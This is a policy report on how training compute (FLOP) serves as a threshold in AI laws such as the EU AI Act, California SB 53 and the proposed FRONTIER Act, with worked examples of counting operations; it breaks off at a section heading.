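# Training compute as a compliance measure for AI across countries

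## What training compute measures and why regulators count it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train an AI model. Several laws now use it to determine which models are subject to extra safety requirements. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and California's frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10^26. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, contained the first such threshold. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office, but the EU had already adopted its Act by then.

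### Operations, totals and speeds

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn define it in *Beyond FLOPs* as a basic calculation between two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. ("Floating-point" describes how computers store numbers that may have a fractional part.) A large model has billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and processing each piece of text in training requires calculations with them. The number of operations therefore increases with both the number of parameters and the amount of data.

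A FLOP count is the total number of floating-point operations in a training run, while FLOP/s is the number performed per second. The two are easy to confuse because many writers use "FLOPs" for both. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one A100 performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand would need a little over five weeks. Real runs take longer because no developer keeps its chips at full speed throughout, but the total for a given model would be the same. A slow run on old chips therefore counts the same toward a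 FLOP threshold as a fast run on new ones. Biden's order had a separate reporting rule for large computing clusters, which used operations per second.

### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, software feeds the model a very large body of text and adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts that text better. All later training is called post-training. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, such as worked examples of one kind of task. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program, and the software adjusts it based on how its attempts score. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

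Some of the data in these stages now come from other models. Training data that a model has produced are called synthetic data. Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model, and can give the student powerful abilities with a fraction of the usual operations.

Inference is the running of a trained model to produce answers. It happens when someone uses a chatbot, but also when a developer has a model generate synthetic training data, so the line between training and inference is not always clear. A single answer takes far fewer operations than a training run. For a model with hundreds of millions of users, however, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that total inference compute may eventually exceed training compute by as much as several orders of magnitude. None of the threshold regimes that *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys imposes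 any duty based on inference compute.

### Scaling laws

Counting operations is useful only if the count is related to what a model can do. Evidence for that relationship comes from scaling laws, which are regularities researchers have found in how models improve as they grow.

Researchers measure improvement by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text; lower is better. (Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale.) When developers increase parameters, data and compute together, loss falls along a smooth curve. Researchers usually fit a power law to it, L = E + A/C^α, where L is the loss, C the training compute, E a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and α constants estimated from past runs. On this curve, multiplying compute by a given factor always removes the same fraction of the loss above E. If a tenfold increase removes a fifth of that loss, the next tenfold increase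 removes a fifth of what remains. It therefore makes sense to set thresholds in powers of ten, and a difference of a few per cent in compute between two training runs indicates next to nothing about the models.

The curve applies only to a particular training method, and a better method shifts it. A chart of loss against calendar time therefore reflects both growth in compute and improvement in method. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined figures that OpenAI had just published for 13 of its models and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Loss figures alone cannot show how much of the acceleration came from more compute.

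Abilities can jump suddenly even when loss falls smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly correct answers. They may well be right, but nearly correct results are often useless in arithmetic or self-driving cars. Heim and Koessler write that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, each imperfectly. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

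### Why regulators chose it anyway

Heim and Koessler nonetheless judged compute the most suitable metric for a first selection of models, mostly for practical reasons. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives a single reason, which is that compute offers an easy but imperfect way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

Much of the case for counting training compute is that developers can work it out in advance. A large training run needs thousands of chips, which the developer has to reserve and pay for, so it calculates the number of operations beforehand. The EU AI Act gives this planning as the reason providers can know before training ends whether their model will meet the threshold. Capability test scores are available only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. Some duties have to apply earlier. For example, a regulator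 that wants a developer to guard a model against theft during training has to know about the run while it is going on. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, gives the example of rules on handling training data, which a developer cannot fairly be expected to follow if it learns only after deployment that they applied.

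Compute is also a single number, and one that is hard to lower without paying for it. A developer might tune a model to score under some limit on a known benchmark while leaving its abilities much as they were. Cutting the training compute, with the method held fixed, produces a weaker model. (Improving the method is another matter, and a large one.)

A compute threshold can also spare small developers from regulation. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the chips for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26, more than most universities and start-ups can afford. The estimate is closer to a minimum than to a typical cost because it assumes a low rental price, covers only the final pretraining run and leaves out staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million, and outside estimates put that model at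 only about a fifth of 10^26 FLOP. The protection for small developers weakens as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite research in which the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubled every 2.1 years. If that continued, the $70 million run of 2024 would cost about $7 million in 2031, even if training methods did not improve.

### Filter or compliance measure

All of these are reasons for using compute as a filter, a rule that determines who is regulated. As Bommasani and colleagues describe thresholds, a regulator compares some quantity with a set value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Their example from banking is the $250 billion in total assets at which a US bank counts as "systemically important". A bank that large gets a closer look because of its size, even if it is very safe and has done nothing wrong. Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to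 work the same way. Compute would determine which developers must report and test their models, and the test results would determine which safeguards they need. EU law leaves room for this approach, since a provider above the threshold may argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

Regulators use a compliance measure differently. They compare the number itself across firms and across countries. One example is a bank's capital ratio, which is the bank's own funds as a share of its risk-weighted assets. Supervisors in many countries set a minimum for it. Training compute would have the same role if governments agreed to cap training runs or to report their largest runs to each other. Developers are already discussing a similar role for perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes it as a metric for comparing developers and informing shared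 safety standards. As Kaplan describes the plan, each laboratory would adopt common limits and commit not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone.

A filter can tolerate much more counting error than a ceiling agreed between two governments. Heim and Koessler write that the exact method of counting is "not critical", because the compute in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. This is true for a filter. A developer that miscounts by a factor of two crosses the threshold about six months early or late, and the tests that follow can correct a wrong selection. Under an agreed ceiling, the same error could make the difference between compliance and a violation.

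### Four tests for a shared measure

Bommasani and colleagues list three practical considerations in choosing a threshold: how early the quantity can be known, how easily and uniformly it can be measured, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first because developers plan training runs in advance. It meets the other two less easily, and a measure shared between countries has to meet them more strictly than a filter does. Those two considerations and the link to risk give four tests for a shared measure: a common definition, comparable results, independent verification and a stable relation to risk.

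Countries currently have no agreed standard for which operations count toward training compute, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Most estimates cover only the final pretraining run, whereas a recital of the EU AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Two regulators could therefore, in good faith, calculate different totals for the same model.

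Agreeing on a definition would not by itself make results comparable. One developer may calculate its total from the model's design and the amount of training data, while another may use the hours its chips ran and a rough estimate of how much of their capacity was used. For a shared measure, a reported 3 × 10^25 FLOP has to represent the same amount of computation whichever company or country it comes from.

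Independent verification matters because developers count their own compute and have an interest in the result. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether it covered them, which led to widespread "null compliance". Compute is easier for outsiders to check than, say, the size of a training dataset, which they may be unable to observe. Cloud providers already bill by the chip-hour, and their records could help verify the total without revealing how the model works. However, many large developers run their own data centres.

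The last test is whether compute has a stable relation to risk. A ceiling that governments agree on this year is worth having only if the same figure represents roughly the same danger some years later, and better methods undermine this by letting developers reach a given ability with fewer operations. This effect is no longer distant. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic stated in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 FLOP, the figure above which California's duties begin.

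## The compute thresholds in law and in current bills

Nearly every compute threshold in force or before a legislature in December 2026 is either 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train is therefore above the threshold in the European Union and below it in California, New York and South Korea. The laws also differ in whether they classify models or companies, and in which body can change the threshold as training methods improve. Most of the American ones add a test of revenue or spending.

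### The European Union

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Article 51 creates a smaller class of models "with systemic risk", defined as those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

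A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a planned model will reach it. The provider may argue in the same notification that its model, exceptionally, lacks the capabilities in question. If the Commission accepts the argument, the model is exempt from the extra duties. The Commission can also apply those duties to a model below 10^25 by designating it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. A model with 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market.

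Under these extra duties, the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. Open-source models subject to these duties lose their exemptions.

Guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025 use a second, much lower figure to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. This criterion is indicative and has less weight than the presumption in Article 51. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify even at 10^24 FLOP, because its range of tasks is too narrow. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider in its own right when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

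The Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months (either can extend the period by another three). Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The guidelines are easier to change because they are the Commission's own and it can revise them itself.

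The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change the compute threshold, and the Commission's original proposal for it left Article 51 unchanged. The best-known change in the Omnibus was to postpone the separate duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring.

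### The 2023 executive order and the state laws

The American figure of 10^26 comes from Biden's Executive Order 14110. Developers of models above it had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, who held the finished model's parameters and how they were protected, and how the model had performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, out of concern that even a fairly small model might help someone design a pathogen. Both figures were to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, which the order told it to update regularly. Commerce proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but had not completed it when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

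The order's threshold of 10^26 operations remained in use after the order was revoked, but its lower threshold for biological models did not. California's legislature used 10^26 in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that covered models above that threshold if the computing for them cost more than $100 million. Governor Newsom vetoed it, arguing in part that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence about smaller ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold but imposes lighter duties.

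SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The order used the same phrase, which prevents a developer from avoiding the threshold by switching to whole-number arithmetic. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains such a model or starts a training run intended to use that much compute. It must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

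The law places heavier duties on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They also have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Violations can cost them up to $1 million each. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year and can recommend changes, but only the legislature can change the 10^26 figure or the revenue test.

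The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 combined 10^26 FLOP with $100 million in computing costs, much as SB 1047 had. Governor Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, replaces the cost test with a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has a related law, SB 315. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) counts it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation that Anthropic, the company he heads, helped to pass.

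### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Its definition of a frontier model follows California's closely, using the same 10^26 threshold and likewise counting compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its treatment of developers is more elaborate than California's, with three tiers that each carry the duties of the tiers below.

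A company would enter the lowest tier by training or starting to train a frontier model. It would have to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model and report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

To fall in the middle tier, large frontier developers, a company and its affiliates must together have had gross revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over the preceding 36 months. These companies would also have to publish a risk framework that meets federal minimum requirements, register with the Under Secretary and pay for an independent audit every year.

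For very large frontier developers, the corresponding figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. These developers would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a federally licensed private evaluator, to judge continuously whether their safeguards are adequate. According to the bill's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the evaluator could see unredacted records at any time and would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

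The Secretary could then suspend the development, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The penalty for breaking an order could reach $10 million per violation per day, ten times the maximum for other breaches. The power would apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, but only to frontier models. It would not cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, even if an evaluator thought the model dangerous.

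The figure of 10^26 would be hard to lower. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to review it at least every two years, taking into account better algorithms, cheaper hardware, development costs and inflation, but could raise it and not lower it. Cheaper computing is a reason to raise the threshold, since a higher one would exempt small companies that had come to cross the old one. Better algorithms can be a reason to lower it, but only Congress could do so.

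States could not fill the gap either, because the bill would bar them from imposing their own rules on frontier developers' risk disclosures, audits and incident reports. Its summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. As of early December, the House has not passed the bill. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to introduce it again if it does not pass before January. Democrats will then control both chambers (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*), and the compute threshold could change along with the rest of the text.

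### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 floating-point operations. A system that meets the threshold is covered only if it also uses the most advanced techniques and poses a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. The operator of a covered system must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a process for handling safety incidents and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The government can raise or lower the threshold by amending the decree, without the National Assembly's approval. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

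China and the United Kingdom do not use training compute to decide which models are subject to safety requirements. China's rules on generative AI depend on how a company uses the model. A company that offers the public a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm, whatever the model's size. The United Kingdom has no general statute on frontier models, and its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with the developers. An international measure based on training compute would therefore require a new rule in China, which has the strongest developers outside the United States.

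| Regime | Figure (FLOP) | Further condition | What crossing it triggers | Who can change the figure | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | None, but the provider may contest the presumption | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Commission, up or down; Parliament or Council may object | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
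| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 (indicative) | Generates text, speech, images or video | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Commission | In use since 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | None | Reports to the Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Ended January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Transparency and incident reports; risk framework for large developers | State legislature | In force since January 2026 |
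| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Safety framework, incident reports | State legislature | Takes effect January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Revenue and spending for the two upper tiers | Reports; then framework and audit; then licensed evaluator | Under Secretary of Commerce, upward only | Before the House |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Most advanced techniques and serious risk | Risk management, results to the ministry | Government, by decree | In force since January 2026; no fines yet |

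### Why the figures differ

EU negotiators settled the main terms of their Act only two months after Biden signed his order, so timing doesn't explain the tenfold difference between the thresholds. Both groups were looking at the same models, the best known being GPT-4. The EU set its threshold below GPT-4's estimated training compute, which covered the strongest models already on sale. The American threshold was about five times that estimate and at first covered no models, which suited the order's purpose of giving the government warning of the next generation.

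By the time SB 53 became law in September 2025 and Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill in 2026, training runs had grown, and 10^26 was no longer well above the compute used for existing models. The drafters kept the figure anyway. One practical argument for keeping it is that a company that already keeps records for California would not need a second set for New York or Washington. But agreement among four laws on 10^26 is weak evidence that four groups of experts found it to be the right level of risk, since most of them seem to have taken it from the same source.

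The cost of a run at each threshold roughly indicates whom the drafters meant to spare. Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $7 million for a run at 10^25 FLOP implies about $70,000 at 10^23, which a university department could afford. The EU accordingly requires only paperwork at 10^23 and reserves testing and risk reduction for 10^25. On the price trend that Heim and Koessler cite, a 10^25 run would now cost about half as much as in 2024, so many companies with substantial investor funding could afford to cross that threshold.

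American drafters have dealt with this by adding revenue and spending tests. These protect small companies better than a compute threshold does, but they also create gaps. A laboratory funded entirely by grants or a government budget could train the largest model in the world and still not count as a large developer under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, because both require revenue. The EU has no financial test and relies on the provider's right to contest the presumption.

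The laws also differ in what the threshold classifies. The EU classifies each model separately. In California and under the FRONTIER Act, one run above 10^26 FLOP makes the company a frontier developer, but the reports it must publish concern only its frontier models. Suppose a company has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and five with 8 × 10^25. EU law would presume that all six carry systemic risk, while California law would count only the first as a frontier model and let the company release the other five without a transparency report. Anthropic may already be in a similar position. It has stated that most of its 2026 Claude models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and backslashN points out that this includes post-training, so the statement covers the stages that the American definitions count.

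### The dispute over a federal line at 10^25

Anthropic has proposed a lower compute threshold for the United States. Its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 recommends federal duties for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026). The duties would include a public risk report every six months, regular review by an independent evaluator and a security programme that can withstand attacks by outsiders and the company's own staff. Amodei compared the proposal to aviation, where aircraft must pass technical inspection before they fly.

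The company then turned the framework into a draft bill and showed it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the text on 16 October. The next day David Sacks, an investor who had advised the Trump administration on AI, asked in a post whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said on 30 November that the bill's threshold was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and argued that well-funded laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than their smaller rivals.

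The argument about costs is right that the burden is relatively heavier for a small company, since an outside evaluation or a security programme costs much the same whether a company has ten million customers or ten thousand. But it does not establish that small companies would bear these costs at all. In the framework, crossing 10^25 has no effect on a company that stays under both financial limits. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, describing the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language.

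Three hypothetical companies illustrate how the proposals classify developers. Each company's revenue and spending have stayed constant for three years, all its revenue comes from AI, and all its spending goes to AI development.

| Company | Largest model (FLOP) | Revenue per year | Spending per year | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
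| Start-up | 3 × 10^25 | $40 million | $200 million | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Mid-sized laboratory | 2 × 10^26 | $100 million | $400 million | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Not covered |
| Efficient giant | 8 × 10^25 | $2 billion | $3 billion | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The start-up, the kind of company Sacks wants to protect, is exempt under all three American texts. The mid-sized laboratory does better under Anthropic's framework than under the FRONTIER Act, even though the Act has the higher compute threshold, because the Act's spending threshold is only $1 billion over three years, while the framework's is $1 billion every year. Lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 affects only the third company, which is rich and has learned to train strong models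 with less compute.

Anthropic's case for 10^25 depends on companies like that one. Anthropic bases its framework's thresholds on its current understanding of the training that a potentially dangerous model requires. It adds that the necessary FLOP may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make more sense. The framework gives no calculation for 10^25 in particular. Anthropic's later statement about its own models is better evidence, since a 10^26 threshold would have missed most of the Claude models of 2026. That statement also weakens Sacks's comparison with 10^27. His figure may be right for the very largest models, but most of Anthropic's recent models used at most ten times 10^25 FLOP.

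Sacks's use of the word "eventually" is easier to defend. As computing gets cheaper, almost any company that trains its own models may exceed 10^25, and then only the financial limits will determine which companies are covered. The framework adjusts its $500 million limit for inflation but not for the growth of the AI industry, and in a much larger industry many ordinary software companies could earn that much from AI. To address this, the framework would have a government agency review the criteria every year, but it is doubtful that an agency could do much under the draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the text "remarkably rigid" and wrote that it gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define what counts as a safe model.

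Most of the other criticism came from people who wanted a stricter bill. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, despite the draft's lower compute threshold, because evaluators would not need a licence and the government would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has promised to rewrite the clause on state laws. Cimino also offered to reconsider the draft's "risk thresholds", meaning the 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage that define a catastrophe, not the compute threshold. Amodei's November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which prompted Sacks's second round of remarks, went further than the draft by proposing legal limits on how fast companies may use AI to improve AI.

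## How the operations in a training run are counted

Developers estimate a model's training compute from its architecture (its design) or from the hardware used to train it, and either method takes only a few multiplications. Deciding which operations to count is harder. Some of these choices change the total by less than one per cent, and others change it by a factor of ten or more.

### Counting from the architecture

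A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it multiplies every parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a large database of AI models, counts this as two operations, to match the way chip makers usually state the speed of their chips. These calculations make up the forward pass, which ends with a prediction of the next token. In the backward pass, the software works out how to change the parameters so that the prediction improves. This takes about four operations per parameter, because at each layer of the model the software has to calculate how the error depends on the layer's parameters and also how it depends on the layer's inputs. (It needs the latter to continue to the layer before.) Together the two passes take about six operations per parameter per token, which gives the usual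 formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Training on the same text again adds to D. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens. The Commission therefore sets D at about 10 trillion.

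The factor of six assumes that training adjusts every parameter, but developers sometimes freeze part of a model during later training, for example when they teach a text model to process images. A frozen parameter takes four operations per token, according to *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

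A larger correction applies to mixture-of-experts models. These contain many subnetworks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so N has to be the number of parameters active for each token. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and its developer trained it on 17 trillion tokens. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, puts the model's training compute at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters in the formula would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 31 times as much and well above the EU threshold. The Commission offers the formula only for some dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For other designs, a developer has to count the operations in one full pass and multiply by the number of passes.

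The formula also leaves out most of the operations in attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the tokens before it. These operations increase with the length of the text. The Commission regards them as negligible when the number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the number of tokens the model can take in at once. For a model that takes in 131,072 tokens, a twelfth is only about 11,000, and even small language models have hundreds of millions of parameters. A model can easily meet this condition and still need noticeably more operations than the formula gives.

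### Counting from the hardware

The other method multiplies four quantities:

C = number of chips × time in seconds × maximum speed in FLOP/s × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' maximum speed that a training run achieves. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 per cent as the usual range for language models. Runs fall short of the maximum because chips wait for data to move through memory, and some calculations cannot start until others have finished. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates the operations for each period separately and adds them up.

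A chip's maximum speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak as 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format and 1,979 trillion in an 8-bit one. Utilisation is a percentage of one of these peaks, so a developer who measured it against the 16-bit peak and then multiplied it by the 8-bit peak would double the operation count.

This method works for any kind of training and doesn't require the developer to reveal the model's design, but it gives a single total for everything the chips did. If a counting rule excludes some of that work, the developer needs separate records to subtract it. When two programs share a chip, it may be impossible to tell their operations apart.

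One of the Commission's own examples suggests how far off a compute estimate can be when utilisation is guessed. For a language model with one billion parameters and 370,000 hours of H100 time, the Commission assumes 50 per cent utilisation and calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The architecture formula gives that total only if the model was trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any model in *UberWeb*'s table. For Llama-3.2-1B, a model of the same size, *UberWeb* calculates 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, a twelfth of the Commission's figure. Probably either the real utilisation was far below 50 per cent or the chips spent many of those hours on something other than training the model itself.

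### One training run counted both ways

Meta published the figures needed for both methods when it released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The architecture formula gives

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

which is also the total that Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

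For the hardware method, Meta's model card gives 30.84 million hours of H100 time, equivalent to about 78 days on 16,384 chips. At the 16-bit peak speed, the chips could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations in that time. Meta measured a utilisation of 43 per cent on 8,192 chips and 41 per cent on 16,384, falling to 38 per cent when it trained on very long texts. At 41 per cent, the total is

(30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

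This is about 19 per cent more than the architecture formula gives. Meta's lowest and highest utilisation figures would put the count at 4.2 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25 operations.

Attention accounts for part of the gap. In a benchmark based on the same model, NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 operations for a text of 8,192 tokens, 9 per cent more than the formula gives. Erben and colleagues counted the whole run in detail, including the roughly 5 per cent that used texts of about 131,000 tokens, and got 4.06 × 10^25 operations, about 7 per cent more than the formula gives.

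The rest of the gap probably comes from hours in which the chips did no useful training. Over one 54-day period, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, most of them from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. After each interruption, the run resumes from the last saved copy of the model and loses any work done since. Meta reports that more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time went to useful training. If the lost share was close to 10 per cent, the hardware total falls to about 4.05 × 10^25, almost exactly the detailed count. The closeness of the match is partly luck, because the lost share may have been smaller and the hours on the model card may include post-training, which the 15.6 trillion tokens do not. Erben and colleagues put Llama's fine-tuning on example answers at only about 1 per cent of pretraining.

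Specialists disagree about which method is better. Epoch AI prefers to count from the architecture when it has enough information, since hardware estimates usually require more assumptions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, accepts both methods but also considers the architecture method more precise. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators because it is simple and keeps the developer's designs confidential. The disagreement partly reflects who is counting. A developer can count from its own architecture without disclosing it, whereas a regulator may find it easier to get records of which chips were used and for how long.

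### What the European Commission counts

The European Commission's guidelines contain the most detailed official counting rule. They build on a recital of the EU AI Act that includes in the total the compute used for all activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission considers a complete list impossible because methods change too quickly, so it asks providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, in particular any that contributes directly to updating the parameters.

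Providers use this broad total, the cumulative training compute, to check whether a model exceeds the threshold for systemic risk. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only operations that contribute directly to parameter updates. Suppose a provider spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP on updating a model's parameters and another 2 × 10^24 on generating private training data. The cumulative total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the model is legally presumed to have systemic risk, although the updates alone are below the threshold.

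The main industry guidance is the Frontier Model Forum's May 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. It is much shorter than the Commission's annex and covers fewer cases.

| Operations | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded versions and exploratory research | Excluded | Discarded versions excluded |
| Recomputation to save memory | Excluded | Excluded |
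| Different number formats | All floating-point formats count equally | All formats count equally, including integers |
| Generating private synthetic data | Included, even for data later discarded | Not addressed |
| Generating public synthetic data | Excluded | Not addressed |
| Attempts in reinforcement learning | Not named, but the general rule covers them | Not addressed |
| Training teacher and reward models | Excluded | Not addressed |
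| Models combined into one | Included | Included if the developer then trains them together |
| Tests of the finished model | Excluded | Not addressed |

Some of the Commission's exclusions are hard to derive from its general rule. A reward model, which scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning, contributes to that model's capabilities, and so does a teacher model in distillation. The case for leaving out their training is practical because, as Erben and colleagues point out, nobody has a reliable way to calculate how much of one model's compute carries over into another that learns from it. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that the teacher largely determines what a student model can learn, so excluding the teacher's training matters a good deal.

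### How much each choice changes the total

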